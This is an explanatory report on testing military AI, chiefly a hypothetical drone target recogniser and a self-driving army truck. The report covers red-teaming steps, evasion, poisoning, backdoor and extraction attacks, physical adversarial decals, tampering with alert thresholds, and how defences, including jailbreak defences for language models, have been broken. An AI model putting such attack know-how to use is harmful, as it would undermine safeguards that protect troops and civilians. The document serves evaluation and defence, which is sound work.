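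Weather, terrain, traffic, friendly units and enemy actions can combine in billions or trillions of ways, so the department advises testers to alternate between cheap tests and realistic ones. They might first run the drone's recogniser through a huge number of simulated scenes and find that it starts to fail in low sun. They would then fly a few real missions in low sun, because those flights would teach them the most. If the results don't match the simulation, they fix the simulation and run it again. If they do match, they add more of the system to the test and repeat the cycle.

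The Department of Defense says that no single method supplies enough evidence and recommends assembling the results of several in an assurance case. It also wants testers to record anything that might defeat their argument. A successful red-team attack would belong in that record. The Department concedes that it is hard to calculate how much overall confidence an assurance case justifies, especially when parts of the case rest on judgment. Adversarial tests have a similar weakness, since the testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong.

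Some of the most useful evidence may come from analysis rather than tests. The guidebook describes a team that studied an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, a type of learned model, after its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but before its test flights. The team traced how instructions passed between the people, the software and the aircraft, and asked what would happen if an instruction came too late or not at all. It found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. The method does not produce a probability, so a demand for a numerical score could easily have displaced it.

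The same guidebook cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The department applies the law to policies that set numerical thresholds, but an example in its AI guidebook describes the same problem in a contract. If the Pentagon rewards the maker of a chemical-weapons detector for catching every attack, the maker will train the detector to avoid misses, and it may give so many false alarms that troops can't use it. If funding depended on a trust score, developers would be similarly tempted to aim for the score.

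In its autonomous-systems guidebook, the department suggests plotting failures, wrong decisions and losses of control as a system develops, and using the trend to predict when the system will be ready. Such predictions call for caution because, according to the department's AI guidebook, errors by learned components are unpredictable in both timing and size. Most of the trend models also ignore changes in the environment, such as an enemy discovering a new camouflage pattern. A downward trend is therefore better evidence that the engineers are fixing the problems they find than that the system will keep working in a war.

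For the final decision, the Department of Defense suggests certifying a system task by task, so the drone could be certified to search open country but not to declare a road clear. This is less convenient than one overall grade, but it gives a commander much more information.

### Faster adoption, fewer testers

In May 2025, after the Pentagon had written these rules, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, saying it was doing redundant work that the law did not require. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small office might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly.

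Hegseth's AI strategy followed in January 2026. It set a target of adopting new AI models within 30 days of their release and provided for a board that can waive testing requirements not in statute. GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the strategy called for an "AI first" force and for measuring how new AI capabilities affect missions. The strategy also redefined "responsible AI", until then the Pentagon's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems, to include using models whose usage policies do not restrict lawful military applications.

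Federal law requires realistic operational tests before a major weapon programme goes into full production, but the requirement to withhold a dataset from the developers comes from the 2024 manual. The board could presumably waive that requirement and leave the operational test in place, which would make the test easier to pass. Exceptions were possible before, but under the manual DOT&E had to approve them for the programmes it oversees. A programme that relies on the manual now should check that the text is current and that nobody has waived the relevant part.

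The manual also excludes generative AI, and many of the newest commercial models are generative. With its 30-day target, the Pentagon therefore wants to move fastest with a kind of model for which its main operational test rules for AI are least useful.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026. Assessment needs staff, and GAO found that the Pentagon's chief AI office faced workforce and collaboration problems in carrying out its responsible-AI policy. GAO recommended that the office address its workforce needs and settle who does what in the forum meant to resolve responsible-AI issues and how often that forum meets.

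The argument for speed is that delay can also lead to deaths. Hegseth's strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend. Long tests can also go out of date. If a developer replaces a model every three months, the results of a six-month test will describe a version that nobody uses. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes a hard case in which commanders badly want a system for an upcoming operation. Deploying it at once could save lives, but testers have not tried it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already misbehaved several times. The guidebook leaves open whether the commanders should use it.

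Critics of the haste think testing and speed are compatible. GAO argues that the Pentagon has to develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it quickly and confidently. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI similarly argued that people hesitate to use systems they have no reason to trust. The autonomous-systems guidebook warns against both fielding new technology faster than the Pentagon can test it and letting the United States lose parity with adversaries because guidance is slow.

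Much of the disagreement is about whether monitoring and quick repairs after fielding can replace testing beforehand. They can correct many ordinary errors, such as the drone mistaking tractors for tanks, because operators will see and report them. They are much less effective against an enemy who has found a pattern that hides his vehicles. He has every reason to save it until he needs it, and the monitoring data won't reveal the weakness before then.

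## Vulnerability assessment of a learned target recogniser

An enemy may be saving a pattern that hides his tanks from the recogniser, so testers need to find the weakness before he uses it. With ordinary software, they can start by checking each program's version number against public lists of known flaws, but nobody publishes such a list for one force's target recogniser. Testers have to experiment on the model to learn where it fails, so the work is closer to a penetration test than the name "vulnerability assessment" suggests.

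### The eight steps

In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, adapted a typical eight-step red-teaming procedure to systems with a learned component. They assume that the whole system is also going through an ordinary cyber assessment. The right-hand column applies their additions to the hypothetical drone.

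| Step | What the learned part adds | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the goal and scope | Say how the model affects the mission; choose threat models | The model must find armoured vehicles; the enemy can paint his vehicles |
| 2. Staff the team | Add experts in machine learning and in attacks on it | An image-recognition researcher joins the network specialists |
| 3. Gather information | Ask developers about data and design; search public research for relevant attacks | The developers started from a model that anyone can download |
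| 4. Discover and scan | Trace where data enter and leave the model, and how the system runs and configures it | Camera, model file, alert settings, radio link |
| 5. Assess vulnerabilities and performance | Look for weaknesses in the model and its supporting software; compare training data with real conditions; plan tests | Hardly any training pictures show snow |
| 6. Exploit and test | Carry out the planned attacks; try unusual inputs; record effects on the rest of the system | Patterned vehicles and snow scenes both cause misses |
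| 7. Analyse the impact | Judge what the failures do to the mission; weigh remedies; repeat steps if gaps appear | Operators catch some misses, but not at night |
| 8. Report | Recommend repairs to the model and the system | Restrict the drone to snow-free daylight for now |

Step 4 can reveal attacks that require no knowledge of neural networks. Suppose the drone alerts its operator when the model's score for "armoured vehicle" passes a threshold stored in a settings file. An intruder who raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 would suppress most of the alerts without changing the model. Smith and colleagues list changing thresholds as one way to subvert a model.

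In step 5, the team reads the code and, if it can, retrains the model to check whether it can reproduce the developers' results. It should also look for failures that don't require a clever attacker, such as those caused by branches, which troops have long used to hide vehicles. The test set in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) has 303 photographs of military vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, and 190 of the same classes without camouflage. Most of the camouflaged vehicles are still easy to see, but tracked vehicles with turrets are hard to tell apart. A recogniser that fails on branches and nets needs work before anyone pays for tests with specially designed patterns.

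The final report describes the cyber weaknesses that could affect the model, its expected performance and the uncertainty about it, its vulnerability to adversarial attack, any data it might leak, and how all this would affect the mission. It must include enough detail for others to repeat the tests and state what the team could not assess for lack of access. Smith and colleagues rate the training and evaluation data as "critical", meaning a team can't assess the model satisfactorily without them, and documentation as only nice to have. A programme office that bought a recogniser without its training data therefore can't get a full assessment, even with good documentation.

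The procedure's rubric grades risk as high, medium or low under four headings. One of them, "model trust", refers to the model's trustworthiness, not to people's attitudes towards it. To be graded low-risk, a model needs explanations that an expert has checked, a measure of uncertainty for its outputs, and defences against adversarial attacks. The rubric requires only that defences be in place, so a model could get this grade with a defence that doesn't work, and many published defences have turned out to be ineffective.

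### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

The drone's recogniser is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that turns the brightness values of a picture into a score for each kind of object. Training sets the numbers, often millions of them, used in those calculations.

In an evasion attack, the enemy changes what the camera records or what the network receives, without altering the network itself. If he has a copy of the network, he can calculate which changes to a picture would lower the score for "tank" and design a pattern that makes them. If he can edit the digital picture, the changes may be too faint for a person to notice. A printed pattern must be bolder to work at a distance and in bad light, but it requires no intrusion. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns that camouflage and deception remain possible even when cyber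 defences are strong.

Poisoning takes place earlier, while the network is learning. An enemy agent at the company that supplies the training pictures could label some tanks as trucks. If this lowered accuracy enough to matter, the withheld test data would probably reveal it. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the poisoned network behaves normally until it receives a trigger, such as a particular marking on a vehicle's roof. The National Academies committee considers testing every possible trigger intractable. It recommends protecting the training data and monitoring the system in use, though a monitor can react only after the enemy has used the trigger.

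In an extraction attack, the enemy sends the network many inputs and studies the outputs. He may then be able to infer some of the training data or train an imitation of the network. The imitation also helps with evasion, because a pattern that fools one network sometimes fools another, an effect researchers call transfer.

Transfer matters in a dispute about how realistic laboratory attacks are. The National Academies committee found that existing research considers attacks that require unimpeded access to the model, which it thought unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems. But it accepted that an enemy might develop an attack on a more accessible model and then use it against a protected one.

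Recent evidence suggests that attacks transfer erratically between models. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed roof decals and tested them in simulated overhead pictures of vehicles. Decals made with full access to SegFormer-B0 and one other network succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in about 15% of cases. They succeeded in 2% against a larger network of the same family and in 78% against DeepLabv3, which the researchers had not used in the design. Keeping a model secret may therefore help a lot or hardly at all, and its owners can't tell which without testing.

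### Why retraining is not a patch

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary flaw, such as the drone's failure to check the signature on its model file, without affecting the rest of the program. But a network's failure to recognise a patterned tank results from the same millions of numbers that allow it to recognise ordinary tanks, trucks and tractors. There is therefore no line of code to correct, and retraining can change all of those numbers.

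Suppose the developers retrain the drone's model on pictures of the pattern. The new version now finds patterned tanks and, like the old one, labels 940 of 1,000 ordinary test pictures correctly. Even with the same score, it may have corrected 30 of the old errors and made 30 errors on pictures the old version got right. If most of the new errors are ambulances labelled as armoured vehicles, the retraining has made the drone more dangerous. To detect this, testers have to compare the two versions' labels picture by picture.

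A more thorough version of this repair is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks throughout training and teach the network to resist them. This helps, but the National Academies committee found that ordinary performance often falls as robustness rises, and that defences trained on known attacks are not effective against novel ones. The committee also warned that too much adversarial training might let an enemy work out from the model's outputs which attacks the developers had prepared for.

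Repairs that leave the network unchanged are often easier to check, because its earlier test results still apply. For example, the force could add an infrared camera, have an operator watch the video, or stop using the drone to declare roads clear.

### One model, two scores

Testers can report the results of the same attacks as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, or as robust accuracy, the share of images the model still gets right. Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a given size alters the model's answer for a particular image.

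Suppose the testers have 1,000 images, each with one armoured vehicle, and the drone's model correctly labels 900 of them. They count an attack as a success only if it makes the model miss one of those 900 vehicles. One imagined enemy has only seen the drone fly over, so he uses a substitute model to design a single printed pattern and puts it on every vehicle. Another has an exact copy of the drone's model and can alter each digital image before the model receives it.

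| | One printed pattern, substitute model | Digital changes to each picture, exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 900 | 900 |
| Successful attacks | 90 | 855 |
| Attack success rate | 90 of 900, or 10% | 855 of 900, or 95% |
| Still correct | 810 | 45 |
| Robust accuracy | 81% | 4.5% |

When testers count this way, robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. For the printed pattern, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A contractor could truthfully advertise the model's robust accuracy as 81% while a critic truthfully put it at 4.5%.

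Shrestha and colleagues found a similar gap in simulation. A decal designed to work on every vehicle succeeded in 10 of 24 pictures, while patterns designed separately for each picture succeeded in all 24. They describe the separate patterns as an upper bound rather than a practical attack, since an enemy can't repaint a truck for each photograph.

The success rate also depends on which images testers count. If they included the 100 images that the model had already got wrong, the printed pattern's success rate would rise from 10% to 19%. They also need a control, because any large sheet on a roof may hide some of the vehicle. If a sheet with an ordinary design makes the model miss 40 of the 900 vehicles, the printed pattern accounts for only about 50 of its 90 successes.

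In simulated tests, Shrestha and colleagues used ordinary decals as a control for specially designed ones. Across four object detectors, between half and nine tenths of the designed decals' apparent success came from the presence of a decal, whatever its design. Against one detector, the designed decal succeeded 5.3% of the time and an ordinary one of the same size succeeded 4.9% of the time.

### Patches and camouflage in the physical world

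Most published results come from patterns that researchers paste into digital pictures, which takes little effort. In the field, an enemy must print the pattern in colours that the printer can produce and fit it on a flat part of the vehicle. The pattern must then be visible in enough detail from the drone's altitude.

Shrestha and colleagues accounted for these limits when designing their decals, and printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to learn which ones their printer could reproduce. Altitude mattered most. In simulated views from almost directly overhead, the decals' success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 69% at 19–30 metres to 4% at 50–63 metres.

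They then put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without the decals, at distances scaled to match real altitudes. None of the attacks succeeded in the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of altitudes, whereas 12% of comparable attacks succeeded in simulation. However, 21 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 13%, so the experiment doesn't establish that the decals work less well in the physical world. One attack succeeded at closer range. The researchers warn against applying their result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

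In an older experiment, reported in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) fixed printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres to the roofs of real cars. They filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone at 60 metres, and measured how much the sheets reduced the detector's confidence that it had found an object. In a car park, the printed patterns reduced it by 88% in digital pictures and by 25% to 79% on real cars, depending on the car and the light. A random pattern reduced it by 51% in the digital test, so part of the effect did not depend on the design.

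Du and colleagues also tried laying patterned strips on the ground around a car. The strips worked better than the roof sheets in digital pictures but worse in a real street, so an assessor who relied on digital tests would have prepared for the wrong attack. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran new digital tests and again found the strips more effective. They suggest that the strips lose more of their effect in the field because small errors in placement matter, whereas a roof sheet moves with the car.

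For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attached patches four feet square to a Jeep in the Mojave Desert, laid others along its route, and filmed it from a drone, mostly from about 120 metres. In digital tests, the larger patch had cut one model's average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, from 0.71 to 0.02, but the researchers could not find a single frame of the drone footage in which a patch worked as intended. They concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated.

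Preparation probably explains much of the difference between the two field tests. Du and colleagues designed their patterns using hundreds of photographs of the street and car park where they tested them, at roughly the right scale. Hartnett and colleagues used pictures of other places and, for all but one patch, made no allowance for changes in size. When they shrank a patch by about a tenth in a digital test, it stopped working. The street and car park results are more worrying because an enemy who knows where he will hide his vehicles can also photograph the place in advance.

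Two newer experiments on scale models had higher success rates. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that camouflage on a 1:18 model vehicle succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of network. The rate was higher in simulation, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, but in a small test that used a projector and 3D-printed models 18 centimetres long.

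Physical results in the literature range from 0% to 100%, so an assessor can't apply a published rate to the drone. The team has to test the drone's own model at the altitudes where it will fly. Field exercises with whole vehicles are the most convincing way to do this, but also the most expensive.

### Stronger attacks lower the score

The Mojave test does not show whether the models were robust or the patches were poor, and the same doubt applies to every measured robust accuracy. Finding the true figure would require trying every permitted change to every image, which is impossible, so testers try some changes and count an image as correct if none of them fools the model. A better attack may fool the model on some of these images, but it cannot undo failures already found. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy for the tested images.

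Shrestha and colleagues describe a case in which a weak attack made a network look immune. Their decal succeeded only 0.5% of the time against UPerNet-Swin-T, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary decal. But the records showed that the attack had been getting worse during the design process. After they changed how the process measured its progress and chose its inks, the decal succeeded 5.9% of the time against the same network, which is still low but more than ten times the original rate.

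Many attacks rely on a gradient, a calculation of how small changes to the picture would affect the network's answer. Some defences disrupt this calculation without removing the network's errors, so standard attacks fail and testers may wrongly conclude that the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on disrupted gradients. Adaptive attacks, designed for each defence, broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

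Developers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences whose developers had attempted such tests. The same problem has since appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

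In 2019, DARPA announced a four-year programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aiming to end this cycle with defences that would work against broad classes of attack, including new ones. GARD also produced tools for testers, such as Armory, a test bed for comparing attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. It supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the software library that Hartnett and colleagues used for their patches. These tools make tests easier to repeat and compare, but they don't guarantee robustness.

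Image models have become more robust, though slowly. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, against a strong set of standard attacks that could make only faint changes to the images. The best accuracy without an attack was close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that larger models and more data would eventually raise accuracy under these attacks to about 90%, but no higher.

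A military test report that gives a robust accuracy should list the techniques the testers tried and the hours they spent, as it should for a failed cyberattack. It should also state whether the testers understood the defence and whether their success rate was still rising when they stopped.

### What a certificate covers

Supporters of certified robustness reply that a proof avoids the problem of stronger attacks, because it shows that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the recogniser's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

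Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed a widely used method, randomised smoothing, in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and chooses the label that the network gives most often. A small change to the original picture can shift only so many of these votes, so a label with a large majority stays the same under any change up to a size that the system can calculate. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label's share of the votes is at least p, this size is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, the size is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Because the system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee has a small, known chance of being wrong.

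The protection lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed model classified 67% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with about 76% for a standard network of the same design. They could certify correct answers for 49% of pictures against changes of size up to 0.5, and later researchers have raised that share to 71%.

The certificate also covers only small changes to the picture. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the picture's brightness values, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an attacker who spread a change of size 0.5 evenly over them could alter each by only about a third of one brightness step out of 255. A printed patch that covers 2% of the picture and changes the values there by 0.3 makes a change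 of size 16 or so, far beyond what the certificate covers.

Other certificates deal with patches directly. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, covers different parts of a picture in turn, so that at least one version hides the patch completely. On ImageNet, it classified 84% of unaltered pictures correctly and could certify correct answers for 62% of pictures against a single square patch covering 2% of the picture. The proof does not apply to larger patches. From a high-flying drone, a whole tank may fill less than 2% of the picture, so a cover large enough to hide the patch would also hide the tank.

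Certificates are most informative when testers combine them with attacks under the same threat model. Suppose an enemy can make only faint digital changes to the drone's 1,000 images. The recogniser still classifies 620 of them correctly under the testers' strongest attack, and a proof guarantees correct answers for 410. The true robust accuracy for these images is then between 41% and 62%. A better attack might lower the upper figure, and a better proof might raise the lower one.

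## How many tests a failure rate needs

The range from 41% to 62% describes how a recogniser handles 1,000 images under one kind of attack. A commander would usually rather know how likely the whole system is to fail the next time a unit uses it. That probability is the most natural measure of trustworthiness, and there is a standard way to calculate how much testing is needed to support a claim about it.

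A hypothetical army truck drives itself from a depot to a forward unit, using a learned model to recognise the road and anything on it. Each run is one trial, and the truck fails if it hits something, leaves the route or does not arrive. If it fails once in 100 runs, an army that sends out 100 such trucks a day should expect about one failure a day.

### Runs without a failure

Let p be the probability that the truck fails on a run, so that it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances on the next, the truck succeeds n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want n to be large enough that a truck with an unacceptable p would probably fail at least once. They commonly allow such a truck a 5% chance of getting through:

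(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The exact answer is 299 runs for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and about 3,000 for 1 in 1,000.

After 299 runs without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the truck's failure rate is at most 1 in 100. The probability that the truck is that good need not be 95%, because it also depends on how common bad designs were before the test, as it does for a system that survives a cyberattack.

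The test is also hard on decent trucks. One that fails once in 200 runs, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. Testers can be more forgiving if they are willing to do more runs. To allow one failure, they add the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For a rate of 1 in 100, this gives 473 runs. Allowing two failures takes 628.

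The testers have to choose the number of permitted failures before they start. If they plan 299 runs, see one failure and then decide to continue to 473, a truck that fails once in 100 runs has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the same rule for car makers. The international standard ISO 21448 uses the failure-free formula in an example about automatic emergency brakes. If the brakes misfire during the test, the car fails. The maker cannot make up for the failure by driving further, and may have to modify the system before starting a new test.

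### Rare failures

When failures are rare and deadly, the formula can require an impractical number of tests. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied it to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

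The table gives the miles needed for deaths and for more common events, using human drivers' rates per 100 million miles.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
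| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The amount of testing in the last row would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well, such as simulation. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with those methods.

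Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has nearly reached the smallest of the figures for deaths, 275 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars have covered 271 million miles without a driver, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But Waymo drove those miles with a service already open to the public, so they don't show that a company could have collected the evidence before release. The 275 million figure also assumes no deaths. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles.

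Driving measures common failures much better than rare ones. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers 4.06. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. An army could learn from a few months of supply runs how often its trucks get stuck, but not how often they kill someone.

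Software engineers had found the same limit decades earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as aircraft controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years.

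Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent ways around the problem, the first of which is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

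The other approach is to have separate teams write two versions of the program, so that one can still work if the other fails. If each version fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same run once in a million. But the failures may not be independent, because the teams may make the same mistake. Checking the one-in-a-million figure directly would take about three million runs, as many as the engineers would have needed without assuming independence.

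Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their rule of thumb was that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A truck that has completed 3,000 runs without failing would have about an even chance of completing the next 3,000.

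It may still be possible to measure more modest failure rates. For the army truck, supporting a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 runs, which would be expensive but possible. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. He therefore expects standards to leave it out, and warns that programmes which only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

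### What earlier evidence can save

Engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics lets them start with a probability based on what they know, called the prior, and update it with the test results. Strigini later helped to develop a cautious version of this method for self-driving vehicles, presented in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

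Suppose simulations and design reviews have made the engineers 90% confident that the truck fails no more than once in 10,000 runs. The army wants 95% confidence in a weaker claim, that it fails no more than once in 1,000. Out of 100 designs with equally good evidence, 90 would meet the stricter goal. The method assumes that the other ten fail just over once in 1,000 runs, which is the worst case for this test because much less reliable designs would be easier to catch.

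After 830 runs each, about 83 of the 90 good designs and four of the other ten would have had no failures. Since 83 of 87 is 95%, the army needs 830 runs and not 3,000. In general, if θ is the engineers' starting confidence, ε is their goal and p is the rate the army wants to claim, the number of failure-free runs is about:

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] ÷ (p − ε)

With a starting confidence of 10%, the truck needs about 5,700 runs, nearly twice as many as without any prior. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. Showing that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers takes 69 million miles without a death if the starting confidence that they are 100 times safer is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

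The saving therefore depends on where the 90% came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, later turned out to be sound. A new kind of learned component may have no such record, and engineers cannot yet prove that its design is correct. Zhao and colleagues place some hope in a simple conventional safety system that monitors the learned one and, for example, brings the car to a safe stop. This is less useful for an army truck, because stopping in an ambush may be the most dangerous thing it can do.

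The method is strict even with a strong prior. No number of failure-free runs by the truck can support a claim stricter than the engineers' original goal. Failures also greatly increase the testing required. In one example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under Kalra and Paddock's approach.

Testers can also reduce the number of runs they need by staging a rare danger. Suppose people step in front of the truck on one run in 50. If testers stage 299 such incidents with dummies and the truck stops every time, they can say that it hits someone on at most 1% of those occasions, or about once in 5,000 runs. Supporting that figure with ordinary runs would take about 15,000. The method works only if the truck reacts to dummies as it does to people and the testers know how often people step out. It also covers only the dangers they thought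 of. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing test driving, including this one, Bayesian statistics and simulation, and found that none could fully replace tests on real roads.

### New conditions, shared failures and new versions

All these calculations assume that p stays the same from the test to the field. Butler and Finelli explain why software has a failure probability even though it does not wear out. A program handles a given input either correctly or incorrectly, and its failures look random because the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. The truck's failure rate therefore depends on both the truck and its surroundings, and it can change as soon as the army sends the same truck to another country.

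The US Air Force had this problem with an experimental target recogniser. Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) that the program performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The 90% was the algorithm's own confidence, not a test score. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, the report does not show which change lowered the program's accuracy.

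Another 3,000 trials with the first sensor would only have made its good result look more certain, whereas ten trials with the second would probably have exposed the problem. A recogniser that is right 90% of the time has less than a 0.2% chance of getting five or fewer right out of ten, while one that is right 25% of the time will nearly always score that low. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), a study by the US Institute for Defense Analyses, concludes that testers have to understand how a system makes its decisions before they can say anything about conditions they have not tried. Testers often can't understand how a learned component makes its decisions.

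The formula also assumes that runs are independent. Suppose the testers complete 300 runs without a failure, ten a day for 30 days, but the truck's model fails in thick dust, which affects every run on the same day. They then have only 30 independent tests, one per day. The result supports a claim that the truck fails on at most one day in ten, which is much weaker than one run in 100. Counting individual pictures would overstate the evidence even more, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 in an hour, most of them nearly identical to the one before.

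Shared failures matter in the field too. Mechanical faults tend to stop one truck at a time, but every truck in a convoy may run the same AI model and drive through the same dust, so they could all fail together. For an army with 100 trucks, a failure rate of 1 in 100 could mean losing one truck each day or losing all of them on one day in 100. The average is the same, but a forward unit might get by with one truck missing and run out of ammunition when all of them stop.

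Retraining creates a different difficulty, because the new model has not completed any of the old one's runs. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence carries over when cars have already driven 69 million miles without a death. All of it carries over if the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse. If they are 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the engineers had strong evidence that the old version met a demanding goal, but have only a fairly weak belief that the new one is no worse. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

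Ten of the trucks, each making four runs a day, would complete 1,200 runs in 30 days. If no run failed, that would support a failure rate of about 1 in 400. If the developers replaced the model every month and the testers started again each time, the tests could never support a rate of 1 in 1,000.

### An enemy who chooses how often to attack

If an enemy discovers that printed boards beside the road stop a truck by making its model falsely detect an obstacle, the enemy will put up more boards. Dust can also stop trucks, but it does not become thicker as a result.

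Let q be the share of runs that the enemy attacks. The overall failure rate is then:

(1 − q) × natural failure rate + q × failure rate under attack

Suppose the truck fails on 1% of ordinary runs and 60% of attacked ones. Even if the truck and its model stay the same, the overall failure rate depends on how often the enemy attacks. It is 1% with no attacks. If the enemy attacks one run in ten, it is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%, and if the enemy attacks half the runs, it is 30.5%.

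This resembles the calculation with the dummies, which multiplied how often a danger occurs by how often the truck mishandles it. The army can count how often people step into the road, and how well the truck brakes has little effect on that number. But the enemy chooses q and can change it after the test, so no number of runs on a test range can determine the overall failure rate.

More testing of ordinary runs would not help much either. Suppose engineers halve the natural failure rate to 0.5%, and testers confirm it with about 600 failure-free runs. If the enemy attacks one run in ten, the overall failure rate falls only from 6.9% to 6.45%. If the enemy then attacks one run in five, it rises to 12.4%.

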